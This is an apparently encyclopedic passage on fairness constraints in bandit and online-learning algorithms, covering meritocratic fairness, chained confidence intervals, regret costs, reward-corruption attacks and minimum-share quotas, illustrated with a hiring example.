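# Fairness constraints in bandits and online learning

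## How bandit algorithms learn, and where unfairness enters

A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses from a list of options while still learning which is best. At each turn it picks one option, observes how that option turned out, and uses the result to make later choices. The options may be drugs, advertisements, songs, loan applicants or job candidates. Besides maximizing its reward, an algorithm with a fairness constraint must treat the options, or the people its choices affect, in some specified way.

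Bandit algorithms take their name from gambling. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes a player facing several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", that look identical but pay out differently. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), W. R. Thompson introduced the problem for clinical trials and Herbert Robbins gave it its modern form. Slivkins notes that the original hope was for "ethical" trials that would yield useful data while harming patients as little as possible. Concern for the people an algorithm learns on is therefore as old as the field, though most of the later theory counted only total reward.

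### The model

Suppose a firm can interview one candidate a day from one of three pools: graduates of a local university (A), career changers (B), and people who apply through a job board (C). Each day is a *round* and each pool is an *arm*. After the interview, the firm records a *reward* of 1 if the candidate proves suitable and 0 if not. An arm's mean reward is then the proportion of suitable people in that pool, which the firm does not know. Suppose the true means are 0.8 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.3 for C.

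A *policy* is the rule that sets the probability with which the firm picks each arm in a given round. It may change daily as results come in. The problem is hard because the firm gets only *bandit feedback*, meaning that it learns about the candidate it interviewed and nothing about the others. Learning is easier with *full feedback*, as when an investor buys one share and can see the prices of all the others by evening.

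*Regret* is the reward that a benchmark policy would have earned over all T rounds, minus the total mean reward of the arms that the algorithm chose. The usual benchmark always plays the best arm. In the example, that benchmark earns 8,000 over 10,000 rounds, while a policy that picks among the three pools at random earns 6,000, so its regret is 2,000.

Regret depends on the benchmark. *Fairness of Exposure in Stochastic Bandits* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2021) compares its algorithms with the best policy that also meets its fairness requirement. If that requirement were to share rounds in proportion to mean reward, the ideal fair policy would earn about 6,780 in the example. An algorithm that matched it would have no regret against the fair benchmark but about 1,220 against the best arm. "Low regret" in two papers may therefore refer to very different losses.

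Regret depends on the feedback as well as the benchmark. Under full feedback, an algorithm that always picks the arm with the best average so far keeps its regret below a fixed ceiling, however long the run. *Bandits with Side Observations* (2018) points out that under bandit feedback, the same rule's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. An algorithm that sees only the outcomes of its own choices therefore has to *explore*, by trying arms that do not look best, as well as *exploit* the arm that does.

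The firm often also knows something about each candidate before it chooses, such as a degree or work history. This information is the *context*. A contextual bandit algorithm looks for the best policy, meaning a rule that maps contexts to arms, because an arm that suits one context may be poor in another.

### Two standard algorithms

Both of the standard algorithms explore where they are uncertain, and they express uncertainty differently. The first uses a *confidence interval*, a range that contains an arm's true mean with a stated high probability. In Slivkins's textbook version the interval runs from the arm's average so far minus √(2 ln T / n) to the average plus the same amount, where n is the number of times the algorithm has tried the arm. With T = 10,000 the margin is 0.43 after 100 tries and 0.09 after 2,500. The *upper-confidence-bound* rule, UCB, then works as follows:

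1. Try every arm once.
2. For each arm, add the margin to the average. The sum is the arm's upper confidence bound.
3. Choose the arm with the highest bound, record the reward, and return to step 2.

An arm can have a high bound because it has done well or because the firm has hardly tried it, and either is a reason to try it again. Unless the intervals fail, which is rare, the rule picks a worse arm only while that arm's gap to the best one is at most twice the margin, so it picks that arm at most 8 ln T / gap² times.

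*Thompson sampling*, the method Thompson proposed in 1933, replaces the interval with a probability distribution over each arm's possible mean. For rewards of 0 or 1 it runs like this:

1. Give every arm two counters, both starting at 1, for successes and failures. Together they define a beta distribution, a bell-like curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 that grows narrower as the counters rise.
2. Draw one random number from each arm's distribution and choose the arm with the highest draw.
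3. Add 1 to the success or failure counter of the chosen arm, and return to step 2.

Thompson sampling chooses each arm with a probability equal to its chance of being the best, given the results so far. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three arms. The algorithm has tried the first two a thousand times each, with estimated means of 0.6 and 0.4, and has barely tried the third, which also has an estimate of 0.4. It picks the three with probabilities of roughly 0.82, 0 and 0.18. It picks the third arm more often than the second, despite their equal estimates, because only the third might still turn out to be the best.

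For decades the method had little theory behind it. Agrawal and Goyal (2011), in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*, gave the first proof that its regret against the best arm grows only with the logarithm of T. A year later Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, showed that for rewards of 0 or 1 it is asymptotically optimal: it meets a lower bound that Lai and Robbins had proved in 1985. That bound says how often any consistently good algorithm must try a worse arm, namely about ln T / K times in a long run. Here K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the worse arm and the best, a measure of how easily data tell the two apart:

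K(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

For B against A, K is 0.028, so B receives about 35.5 × ln T rounds. C receives about 1.7 × ln T rounds.

| Arm | Mean reward | Rounds out of 10,000 | Rounds out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | about 9,657 | about 999,486 |
| B | 0.7 | about 327 | about 490 |
| C | 0.3 | about 16 | about 24 |

These are leading terms, and a real run will differ from them by some constant. By these terms, when the run is a hundred times longer, B's count rises by half and its share falls from about 3 per cent to one round in two thousand. UCB in the form above moves away from B more slowly, choosing it at most about 11,000 times in a million rounds, but B's share still shrinks as the run gets longer. A pool that is seven-eighths as good as the best one ends up with almost none of the interviews.

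### Four sources of unfairness

The algorithm in that table worked as intended. It learned quickly, and its regret against the best arm is tiny, about 41 out of 8,000 in the shorter run. Wang and colleagues call the outcome a winner-takes-all allocation. In their example, a website promotes new music albums, and the algorithm soon settles on the one with the highest click rate, even if others are almost as good. The other musicians lose their audience over a difference that listeners would barely notice. Gajane, Saxena and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning*, note that it is easy to construct an algorithm with optimal regret that does unacceptably on fairness. Better learning would not fix this, because the best-arm benchmark itself never chooses B. Whether that is unjust depends on what B is, since a pool of applicants may well have a claim to a share of the selections,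 while a drug has no claim to a share of patients.

Early noise can also have the opposite effect and shut out the best arm. This mostly affects the greedy rule, which always picks the arm with the best average so far. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, describe the classic case: the rule samples each arm once, the best arm returns 0, another returns 1, and the rule never tries the best arm again. In the running example, the first candidate from A, the best pool, fails with probability 0.2, and at least one of the other two pools' candidates succeeds with probability 0.79. So in about 16 per cent of runs the firm drops its best pool for good after one bad interview. Slivkins and colleagues prove that, over a broad range of problems, the greedy rule has a positive probability of getting stuck for ever unless almost any sensible algorithm would solve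 the problem. Varied contexts can prevent this in some settings.

UCB and Thompson sampling avoid the trap by exploring, but exploration also harms some people. Suppose the three means are recovery rates for three drugs, with one patient treated per round. A trial that gives each drug to 300 patients before settling on the winner cures about 60 per cent of its first 900 patients and, if it picks correctly, 80 per cent of everyone after them. The early patients bear the risk of getting a worse drug, while the knowledge gained mainly helps later patients, who differ only in when they fell ill. UCB and Thompson sampling reduce this harm by dropping bad drugs sooner, but the patients they give C to are still disproportionately early ones. Total regret doesn't show this unfairness because it adds up losses without regard to who bears them.

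Less exploration would reduce the harm to early patients but raise the risk of lock-in. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026) study this trade-off in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, using a greedy algorithm that scores each arm as (successes + α) / (tries + β). With α = β = 5, an arm whose only try failed still scores 5/6, or 0.83, so the algorithm returns to it once its rivals' scores drop below that. Larger values reduce the probability of settling on a worse arm exponentially, but they lengthen the early period in which worse arms are still being tried. They argue that, over a fixed number of rounds, the best setting leaves some chance of permanent error, and in their experiments such rules match or beat Thompson sampling. That setting suits someone who cares about average reward, but it doesn't protect a good pool in the runs where the algorithm settles on a worse one.

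The last source of unfairness is having less data on some groups than on others. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 firm that rejected 95 per cent of applicants on their résumés alone. Black and Hispanic candidates made up 13 per cent of applications and under 5 per cent of hires, so the firm's records held few successes among them for a model to learn from. The study compared supervised learning, the usual approach, which picks the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired, with UCB, which adds a bonus for uncertainty. Under human recruiters, 9.4 per cent of interviewees were Black or Hispanic. Supervised learning would have cut this to 4.2 per cent, and UCB would have raised it to 24.3 per cent.

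The study estimates that both algorithms chose better candidates than recruiters did. The firm would have hired 27 per cent of UCB's interviewees and 32 per cent of supervised learning's, against 10 per cent of the recruiters'. Many of the people the algorithms picked were never interviewed, which is a case of *selective feedback*, in which outcomes exist only for those whom the firm accepted. Li and colleagues inferred the missing results from similar applicants, which works only if recruiters saw nothing important that the data omit. Two other methods with different assumptions also favoured the algorithms over the recruiters. UCB is still not a fairness method, because its bonus depends on uncertainty, and 24.3 per cent is nearly twice the two groups' share of applications. If the firm had had little data on some other group, the bonus would have favoured that group instead.

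### Whom a constraint protects, and when it binds

These harms fall on different parties, and a constraint that protects one may do nothing for another. Some constraints protect the *arms* by forbidding the algorithm from favouring a worse arm over a better one, guaranteeing each arm a minimum share of rounds, or tying its share to its merit. Others protect the *people who arrive in rounds*, such as the patients in the trial. A third kind protects *groups* by requiring a statistic such as the selection rate to be comparable between them. The last kind protects *agents who share one decision*. For example, three managers who must share whichever analyst the firm hires may each rate that analyst differently. The algorithm then receives three rewards per round, and it can keep pleasing two managers while the third does badly. Reuel and Ma (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, survey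 several solutions, including maximising the reward of the worst-off agent and penalising unequal rewards.

What an arm represents is a modelling choice. *Making the Cut* (Schumann, Lang and colleagues, 2019) treats every applicant as an arm, so a fairness guarantee for arms would protect applicants directly. Li and colleagues have only two arms, "interview" and "do not interview", and treat the applicant as context, so a guarantee for arms would protect nobody. In *Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016), which began the study of fairness in bandits, each arm is a population and the context describes the individual who appears from it in each round. The paper's fairness rule still applies to individuals rather than groups. If one population is less creditworthy on average, the algorithm may give it fewer loans, as long as it never favours the less creditworthy of the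 individuals it is choosing between.

Constraints also differ in when they must hold. The rule of Joseph and colleagues must hold in every round, with high probability over the whole run, so it restricts the algorithm even in the first round, when it has the least data. Other constraints must hold only on average. *On the Regularity and Fairness of Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandit* (2025) requires each arm to receive at least a set average reward per round. It treats the regularity of those rewards as a separate goal, because an arm can meet the average and still go long periods without reward. For example, if only the final total counts, a firm that must give pool C a tenth of 10,000 interviews could interview nobody from C for the first 9,000 and only people from C after that. Wang and colleagues take a middle course. They sum the distance between the policy in use and the ideal fair policy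 over all rounds, and prove that this *fairness regret* grows more slowly than the number of rounds. This allows early unfairness, but the average unfairness per round must shrink towards zero.

The stricter such a guarantee is, the more rounds it needs before it becomes meaningful. *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (2025) scores an algorithm by an average over rounds that gives more weight to the worst-off rounds as a parameter p decreases. When p is below −1, the bound on regret against the best arm grows exponentially with |p| unless the number of rounds exceeds p² × k^(|p|/2), where k is the number of arms. With ten arms and p = −10, that threshold is ten million rounds. The threshold comes from one proof, and whether another algorithm could do better is still unknown. Even so, it is discouraging for a firm that holds one interview a day or a trial with a few hundred patients.

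## Never favouring a worse arm: meritocratic fairness

The rule of Joseph and colleagues asks for something few people would refuse: an algorithm should never prefer a worse option to a better one, even while it is still learning which is which. The usual name for this is *meritocratic fairness*, where merit means an arm's mean reward and nothing else. Write p_t(i) for the probability with which the algorithm picks arm i in round t, given all it has seen so far, and μ_i for that arm's true mean. An algorithm is *δ-fair* if, whatever the true means happen to be, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every round and every pair of arms at once:

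p_t(i) > p_t(j) only if μ_i > μ_j

The condition refers to true means, which the algorithm does not know, so favouring a worse arm because of a lucky streak breaks the rule. Two arms with equal means must get equal probabilities. But the rule does not require the algorithm to favour a better arm, so a firm that always picks its pools at random is fair. So is a firm that knows the means and always picks A. The difficulty is moving from random choice to always picking A without breaking the rule.

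The standard algorithms break this rule. UCB gives one arm probability 1 and the others 0, so when it first tries pool C, it favours the worst pool over both of the others. Thompson sampling favours a barely tried arm less strongly, but still over a well-tried one with the same estimate, even though the barely tried arm may turn out to be worse. Both algorithms favour arms because they are uncertain, which the rule allows only when the arm really is better.

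### Chained confidence intervals

FairBandits, the algorithm that Joseph and colleagues designed to meet the rule, gives two arms the same probability for as long as it cannot tell them apart:

1. Put all k arms in the active set, each with a confidence interval from 0 to 1.
2. Find the active arm with the highest upper bound.
3. Link any two active arms whose intervals overlap. Keep every arm that a series of links connects to the arm from step 2, and drop the rest for good.
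4. Pick one of the remaining arms at random, all with equal probability. Record the reward, update that arm's average and interval, and return to step 2.

Step 3 makes the algorithm slow. Suppose A's interval overlaps B's, and B's overlaps C's, but A's lies wholly above C's. The intervals already show that A beats C, but the algorithm still cannot favour A over B, because the two may be equal, or B over C, for the same reason. It must therefore set p(A) = p(B) = p(C). Joseph and colleagues call such arms *chained*. The algorithm can safely drop an arm only when that arm's interval lies below the interval of every arm that remains.

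The three pools have true means of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average is likely to stray from the true mean, gives each pool a 99 per cent interval with a margin of √(ln 200 / 2n), or about 1.63/√n, after n interviews. If every interval is centred exactly on its pool's true mean, the run goes as follows.

| Interviews per pool | A | B | C | Pools still in the draw |
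|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 0.55 to 1.00 | 0.45 to 0.95 | 0.05 to 0.55 | A, B and C |
| 67 | 0.60 to 1.00 | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.10 to 0.50 | A and B |
| 1,060 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.65 to 0.75 | dropped | A |

The confidence intervals for A and C stop overlapping after about 43 interviews each, but B's interval overlaps both until each has had about 67. The firm then splits interviews equally between A and B until each has had about 1,060, around day 2,190. By then it has lost about 140 suitable candidates compared with always interviewing from A. For an efficient unconstrained algorithm, the leading terms given earlier came to a loss of 41 over 10,000 days.

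Even this estimate is too optimistic. A 99 per cent interval is right 99 per cent of the time at one moment, but the firm uses its intervals every day and must never act on a wrong one. FairBandits therefore spreads the failure probability over the rounds, giving round t a share of 6δ/(π²t²), and these shares add up to at most δ however long the run. The margin becomes √(ln((πt)²/3δ) / 2n). With δ = 0.01, C now stays in the draw for about 237 interviews per pool, and the intervals for A and B separate only after about 4,840 interviews each, close to day 9,900. The firm would spend 27 years choosing between its two best pools with equal probability, and would miss about 600 suitable candidates.

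### The price in rounds

Joseph and colleagues prove that the regret of FairBandits against the best arm is at most of the order of √(k³ T ln(Tk/δ)), provided δ is below 1/√T. The k³ comes from the chain. By round t, an active arm has been tried about t/k times, so its interval is about √(k/t) wide, ignoring logarithms. A chain may include k such intervals, so its worst arm can be k times that width below the best. The loss in round t is then about k^(3/2)/√t, which sums to about √(k³T) over T rounds. Without the fairness rule, the corresponding worst-case regret is about √(kT).

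The bound is uninformative until T exceeds k³, because before then it is at least as large as the maximum possible regret. For ordinary algorithms the threshold is about k. With a hundred arms, ignoring constants, that means a million rounds instead of a hundred.

No cleverer algorithm can escape the cube. The proof uses a family of problems in which arm i has a mean of either 1/3 + i/3k or 1/3 + (i + 1)/3k, each with probability one half. With ten arms, the lowest has a mean of 0.367 or 0.4, the next 0.4 or 0.433, and so on up the ladder, so any two neighbours have a one-in-four chance of being exactly equal. The argument then has three steps:

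1. A fair algorithm may not treat two neighbours differently while the data leave more than a small chance, of the order of δ, that they are equal.
2. To decide between two values that lie 1/3k apart, it needs about k² ln(1/δ) observations of an arm.
3. Until it has them for at least one arm, every neighbouring pair must get equal probabilities, and so must all k arms. Each arm then receives only one round in k, so the wait is about k³ ln(1/δ) rounds.

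During the wait, the algorithm earns about 0.53 per round with ten arms, while the best arm earns at least 0.67. Joseph and colleagues add that their results, including this one, still hold if the rule only requires arms with equal means to get equal probabilities. The lost reward therefore comes from requiring equal treatment of equal arms, the least controversial part of the rule.

### A different person in every round

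In the contextual version, each round brings a new loan applicant from each of k populations, and a separate unknown function for each population maps an applicant's features to the chance of repayment. How much regret fairness adds now depends on how hard those functions are to learn with certainty.

Joseph and colleagues make this exact through an older model of learning called KWIK ("knows what it knows"). A KWIK learner receives examples one at a time. For each, it must either predict a value within ε of the truth or return "I don't know" and then observe a noisy outcome. Most learning models tolerate occasional wrong predictions, but a KWIK learner's predictions must all be this accurate with high probability. Its *KWIK bound* is the largest number of times it can be forced to return "I don't know".

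A fair algorithm can be built from a KWIK learner by running one copy for each population. If any copy returns "I don't know" about its current applicant, the algorithm picks an applicant at random from all k. If every copy makes a prediction, the algorithm treats each prediction as a narrow confidence interval, chains the intervals as before, and picks at random from the top chain. The rounds that pick from all k applicants add the most regret, and the KWIK bound limits their number.

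The construction also works in reverse, using a fair bandit algorithm to estimate applicant x's chance of repayment. The algorithm is given x and an imaginary rival whose chance is known, first 0, then 0.1, and so on up to 1, and the probabilities it would assign to each are recorded. If it favours x over a rival at 0.6 and favours a rival at 0.7 over x, then x's chance must lie between the two, because a fair algorithm favours only better candidates. If it gives x and the rival equal probabilities in both cases, the answer is "I don't know". But x cannot be as good as both rivals, so in at least one case the algorithm would choose a worse candidate half the time. An algorithm with low regret cannot do that often, so there must be few "I don't know" answers. A fair algorithm with low regret must therefore learn enough to estimate every arm accurately, including those it will never choose.

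Whether fair learning is feasible depends on the problem's KWIK bound. Linear functions of d features have a KWIK bound polynomial in d, so fair learning there is slower but feasible. Conjunctions have no such polynomial bound. In a conjunction, an applicant repays only if they meet every condition on an unknown list, such as having a degree, a clean driving record and no past default.

An unfair algorithm learns such lists easily. It starts with every attribute on the list and removes any that a borrower who repaid lacked. Its total regret against the best choice in each round is at most of the order of k²d. Along the way it refuses some applicants who would have repaid, because they lack an attribute it hasn't yet removed, while lending to others who have every attribute still on the list. The fairness rule forbids this, and on the worst sequence of applicants any fair algorithm has a regret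 of the order of 2^d, where 2^d is about a million for 20 attributes.

### Larger pools and endless choices

The model so far assumes one applicant from each group and one winner, so applicants compete in a way that real lending need not require. *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) drops both assumptions. Up to k applicants arrive in each round, from any mixture of groups, and the algorithm may select one, a fixed number, or any number of them. A single linear function gives everyone's quality. The algorithm fits this function by regularised least squares, builds an interval around each applicant's predicted quality, and links overlapping intervals into chains. It then accepts whole chains from the top down. If a chain has more applicants than there are places left, the algorithm fills those places by drawing lots within that chain.

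The regret bound for linear functions is also tighter. With ten populations and ten features, it becomes nontrivial after about a million rounds, compared with about a billion for the old bound.

To show what the rule prevents, the sequel by Joseph and colleagues simulates a version of UCB that hires every applicant with a positive upper bound. Ten applicants, each with two features, arrive in each of 10,000 rounds. An applicant counts as mistreated if the algorithm rejected them in a round in which it hired someone of lower expected quality. Averaged over 100 runs, nearly 400 of the 100,000 applicants were mistreated.

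In a second simulation, each applicant has two features, only one of which affects quality. The features always agree for the majority, who make up 80 to 95 per cent of applicants, and vary independently for the minority. Over the first 25 rounds, members of the majority were significantly more likely to be mistreated, because UCB gives a bonus to people whose estimated quality is less certain. The same bonus raised the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees in the hiring study described earlier. Joseph and colleagues point out that the group with a history of discrimination can be the majority in a given sample, as in criminal sentencing.

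The set of options can also be infinite. Suppose the algorithm may choose any point in a square and the reward is a linear function of the two coordinates. A linear function always reaches its maximum over a square at a corner, so an ordinary algorithm only needs to find the right corner. FairGap, the algorithm in the follow-up paper, compares the two corners that look best. If their confidence intervals do not overlap, it picks the better one. Otherwise it picks a point at random from the entire square. Its regret against the best point is of order ln T / Δ², where Δ is the true difference in reward between the best corner and the next best.

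The guarantee depends on the problem through Δ, and the lower bound shows that this dependence is unavoidable. Suppose the reward for a point in the square is its first coordinate plus a tiny unknown multiple, positive or negative, of its second. An ordinary algorithm goes to the right-hand edge and loses almost nothing even if it chooses the wrong end. A fair algorithm cannot favour either of two points that lie one above the other, since it does not know the sign of the multiple. It also cannot favour a point over another that lies slightly to the left but much further up, because the multiple might be large enough to make up the difference. A chain of such comparisons connects all the points in the square, so the algorithm must choose at random from all of them until it knows the sign. This takes at least 1/Δ rounds, up to logarithmic factors, and each of those rounds adds a constant amount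 to the regret.

Regret is even worse on a circle. A circle has no corners, so Δ is zero, and however much data the algorithm has, it cannot rank some neighbouring points. Links between neighbours run around the whole circle, so every fair algorithm picks at random forever and its regret grows in proportion to T. Infinite sets of options rarely represent people, and unfairness to a point on a circle hardly matters in itself. The result matters because it isolates the cause of the added regret. Intermediate options link the best to the worst, and the more of them there are, the longer the algorithm must treat all options alike.

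### When today's choice changes tomorrow's

A firm that recruits from a new pool also changes who applies next year. The standard model for such effects is a *Markov decision process*, which has n states with k actions in each. An action brings a reward and moves the system to another state. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues, 2017) extends the rule against favouring a worse arm to this model. It measures an action's merit by its long-term reward, assuming the best possible choices afterwards, because a rule based on immediate reward would forbid any short-term sacrifice for a later gain. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ below 1.

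Here the exact rule can make learning impractically slow. The proof uses a row of n states with two actions in each, left and right. Right moves one state along and left returns to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5, except the last, which gives either 0.5 or 1. If it gives 0.5, left and right are equally good everywhere. Until the algorithm has seen the last state, it cannot rule this out, so it must choose left or right with equal probability each time, and it reaches the end only after an unbroken run of rights. With 20 states, that takes about a million rounds on average, while an unconstrained algorithm could get there in 19. For k actions, the number of rounds grows like k^n.

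Jabbari and colleagues try two ways of loosening the rule:

- *Approximate-choice fairness* lets the algorithm give a worse action a slightly higher probability, by at most α. The cost remains exponential in the number of states, because a coin with a small bias still rarely comes up the same way 19 times in a row.
- *Approximate-action fairness* lets the algorithm favour an action freely, so long as its long-term reward is at most α below that of the action it passes over.

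Approximate-action fairness helps. In a long enough row, discounting makes the reward at the far end worth less than α at the start, so the algorithm no longer has to treat left and right alike.

Their algorithm, Fair-E³, takes random walks from any state it does not yet know well. In a known state, it removes every action whose estimated value is more than α below the best. If the remaining actions give it a good enough chance of reaching an unknown state, it tries to reach one. Otherwise, it collects reward. The number of rounds it needs is polynomial in the number of states but exponential in 1/(1 − γ), and Jabbari and colleagues prove that this exponential dependence is unavoidable.

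The bound is polynomial but far too large for a recruiting firm to use. It contains the factors n⁵, k^(1/(1−γ)+5) and 1/(1 − γ)^12. With two actions and γ = 0.9, the last two alone multiply to more than 10^16. Jabbari and colleagues did not try to optimise these factors.

### Fair for every possible context

Joseph and colleagues' guarantee covers only the applicants who actually turn up. Zhang and Wang (2026) require a stronger guarantee in *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits*. Their arms are fixed, like the creators on a video platform, and the context describes the viewer who has just arrived. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rule must hold in every round for every viewer who could arrive. Otherwise, a creator could systematically lose out with some rare kind of viewer, and no check of past rounds would reveal it.

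For rewards that are linear in the context, Zhang and Wang's algorithm starts with a short phase of random choice, its length proportional to ln T, and uses the results to screen out arms that are clearly worse for the current viewer. It then estimates the remaining arms from all the data and picks at random among those it can chain to the best, with a threshold that shrinks like √(ln T / t). The chance that it ever breaks the fairness rule is at most 1/T. Its regret against the best arm for each context is of the order of (ln T)², while the best unconstrained algorithms achieve ln T. Zhang and Wang prove that no algorithm with the same fairness guarantee can achieve a lower order of regret, so the fairness guarantee adds a factor of ln T.

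That logarithm comes from arms the algorithm cannot yet tell apart. To keep its probability of error down to 1/T, it can estimate each arm's reward in round t only to within about √(ln T / t). The contexts in which two arms differ by less than this form what Zhang and Wang call a "Fairness-Induced Confusion Zone", where the algorithm must choose each arm with equal probability. The chance that the next viewer falls in the zone and the loss if that happens are both proportional to the zone's width. The expected loss in round t is therefore proportional to (ln T)/t, which adds up to (ln T)² over T rounds. An unconstrained algorithm picks whichever arm looks better, so it goes wrong only where the gap is smaller than its typical error of about 1/√t. It loses about 1/t per round, which adds up to ln T.

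With 10,000 rounds the extra factor is about nine, ignoring constants. This is much milder than the earlier results, partly because Zhang and Wang assume that contexts are independent draws from one distribution, that near-ties are rare, and that each arm is clearly the best for some fixed share of viewers. Joseph and colleagues let an adversary choose who arrives, and their exponential regret for conjunctions depends on that.

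Zhang and Wang also study rewards that vary smoothly with the context, without assuming a particular functional form. Fairness then raises regret by at most a power of ln T, as long as the reward functions are not both too smooth and too well separated for the number of features. This setting is difficult because the algorithm must learn each region of the context space separately. With two arms, an existing unconstrained algorithm satisfies the fairness rule, because knowing that one arm is worse gives the full ranking. With three arms, it can break the rule by dropping arm C once it knows C is not the best, while continuing to draw arm B, which could be worse than C.

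### Corrupted rewards

A fair algorithm uses its reward data to justify preferring one arm over another, so anyone who can falsify the data can make an unjustified preference look justified. For example, sellers buy reviews and creators inflate their clicks. Zhang and Wang model an attacker who can alter the observed rewards by a total of at most C over the run. They assume the worst case, in which the attacker knows the true reward functions and sees each context and choice before acting.

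The most troubling attack exploits two creators who are exactly equally good for some region of viewers. The attacker corrupts one creator's early results there, so the algorithm concludes that this creator is worse and permanently removes it from the draw in that region. The other creator then gets all of those viewers. Regret does not rise, because the viewers are equally well served either way, so a platform that monitors only its total reward could not detect the attack. Zhang and Wang prove that a budget growing only like a power of ln T is enough to make the number of unfair rounds proportional to T, while the bound on regret stays of the same order. The proof is for their algorithm for smooth rewards, since two different linear functions cannot agree over an entire region. With a similarly small budget, a cruder attack that makes a good arm look bad causes both lasting unfairness and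 regret proportional to T, in the linear case as well.

The robust linear algorithm defends against attacks by requiring more evidence. It lengthens the opening phase by an amount proportional to the attacker's budget C and widens the threshold by a term proportional to C/t. Its regret is of the order of (ln T)² + C, which is again the best possible. However, the algorithm needs to know C in advance, and a learner would not normally know it.

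Zhang and Wang tested the linear algorithms on simulated data with ten arms and ten features, over 5,000 rounds without an attack and 10,000 rounds in which an attacker with a budget of 200 tried to make five arms look very poor. They also used data on 6,497 real wines, each described by 11 chemical measurements. In this test, a broker assigns each wine to an economy, mid-range or premium agent, whose profit depends on the wine's quality score through formulas that Zhang and Wang chose. They counted a round as unfair if, for that round's context, some arm was more likely to be chosen than an equal or better one. In the wine test they ignored differences in reward below 0.01. Each cell in the table gives regret against the best arm for each context, followed by the number of unfair rounds, both averaged over ten runs.

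| Algorithm | Simulated | Simulated, attacked | Wine | Wine, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 425; 12 | 7,069; 4,752 | 1,077; 168 | 2,737; 3,409 |
| Robust fair | not run | 2,771; 446 | not run | 1,775; 251 |
| UCB | 319; 352 | 3,525; 3,902 | 667; 693 | 2,770; 3,640 |
| Greedy | 625; 785 | 5,192; 5,054 | 944; 1,029 | 2,782; 3,660 |
| Random choice | 11,413; 0 | 22,860; 0 | 2,147; 0 | 2,147; 0 |

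Without an attack, the fair algorithm had a third more regret than UCB in the simulation and about 60 per cent more on the wines, but far fewer unfair rounds. Most of its regret in the simulation comes from the opening phase of about 170 rounds of random choice. The theorem allows any violation in only one run in 5,000, yet there were 12 unfair rounds. Zhang and Wang replaced the theoretical constants with hand-tuned ones, which is necessary to get results in a run of this length, and the guarantee does not apply to the tuned version. The wine test also falls outside the theorem, because the mid-range agent's formula never makes it strictly the best choice.

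Under attack, the fair algorithm had more regret than greedy and UCB in the simulation, and more than random choice on the wines. The robust version did much better, although on the wines it had only 17 per cent less regret than random choice. The algorithms for smooth rewards showed a similar pattern. In a simulation with four arms, the fair one averaged 0.1 unfair rounds, against 939 for an unconstrained algorithm, and also had lower regret. Under attack, its count rose to 3,043 in 10,000 rounds, compared with 148 for the robust version. Regret rose together with unfairness in all these attacks, so the experiments illustrate the crude attack, while the evidence for the hidden attack is the proof.

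### Is the rule too weak?

Once the firm has established that A is better than B, the rule lets it give A every interview from then on, even if the means are 0.701 and 0.700. B had an equal share of the interviews for most of 27 years only because the firm did not yet know which was better, and that share ends on the day the intervals separate. An unconstrained algorithm would have reached the same winner-takes-all allocation sooner. Jabbari and colleagues concede a further gap, which they call "conditional discrimination". A firm could always take the applicant from group A when that applicant is stronger, and toss a coin when the applicant from group B is stronger. It would comply because it never favours the weaker applicant, but group B would be treated worse.

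The rule's defenders answer that they meant it as a minimum. In their follow-up paper, Joseph and colleagues call it *weakly* meritocratic and describe it as a necessary condition for fairness, but not necessarily a sufficient one. This strengthens their impossibility results, which also apply to any rule that includes this one. It also makes their algorithms less impressive, as they concede. The answer defends the theory well, but it is less help to a firm that wants to know whether its hiring is fair, because a firm can satisfy the minimum and still shut out a pool that is almost as good as the best. *Calibrated fairness* and *fairness of exposure* address this by giving such a pool a lasting share that reflects its merit.

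The rule forbids even a single unfair round, which others may find too strict. Joseph and colleagues reply that nobody knows how to permit a small fraction of unfair decisions without also permitting discrimination against a correspondingly small group of people. The 400 mistreated applicants in their simulation were only 0.4 per cent of the total, but a rule that tolerated that percentage would also allow all 400 to come from one minority.

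The rule also assumes that the recorded reward measures merit. The sequel states that it does not promise to correct for past inequities or biased data. If the firm's interviewers mark career changers down, B's recorded average will settle below its true one, and the algorithm will eventually favour other pools over B with high confidence. Biased marks affect the algorithm as an attacker's false rewards would, except that no budget limits them. *Group meritocratic fairness* avoids part of the problem by ranking each candidate within their own group and comparing those ranks, so a penalty applied equally to everyone in a group does not change the result.

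## Guaranteeing each arm a minimum share

A *minimum-share constraint* requires the algorithm to give each arm i at least a fraction r_i of the rounds, however that arm performs. It therefore protects pool B permanently, whereas the meritocratic rule protects B only while the firm is unsure how good B is. The designer chooses these fractions, or *quotas*, in advance, and they cannot add up to more than 1.

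Suppose the firm reserves 20 per cent of its interviews for each pool. If it knew the true means, it would give B and C exactly 20 per cent each and A the other 60 per cent, finding 0.68 suitable candidates per interview. Without quotas it would interview only from A and find 0.80. Over 10,000 interviews the difference is 1,200 suitable candidates, of which C's quota accounts for 1,000 and B's for 200. Learning cannot reduce this loss, because the firm would incur it even if it knew all three means from the start.

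### When the algorithm must meet the quota

Li, Liu and Ji (2019), in *Combinatorial Sleeping Bandits with Fairness Constraints*, use the weakest form of the constraint, requiring only that each arm's expected share reach r_i as the number of rounds goes to infinity. An algorithm can meet this condition and still neglect an arm for a finite period of any length.

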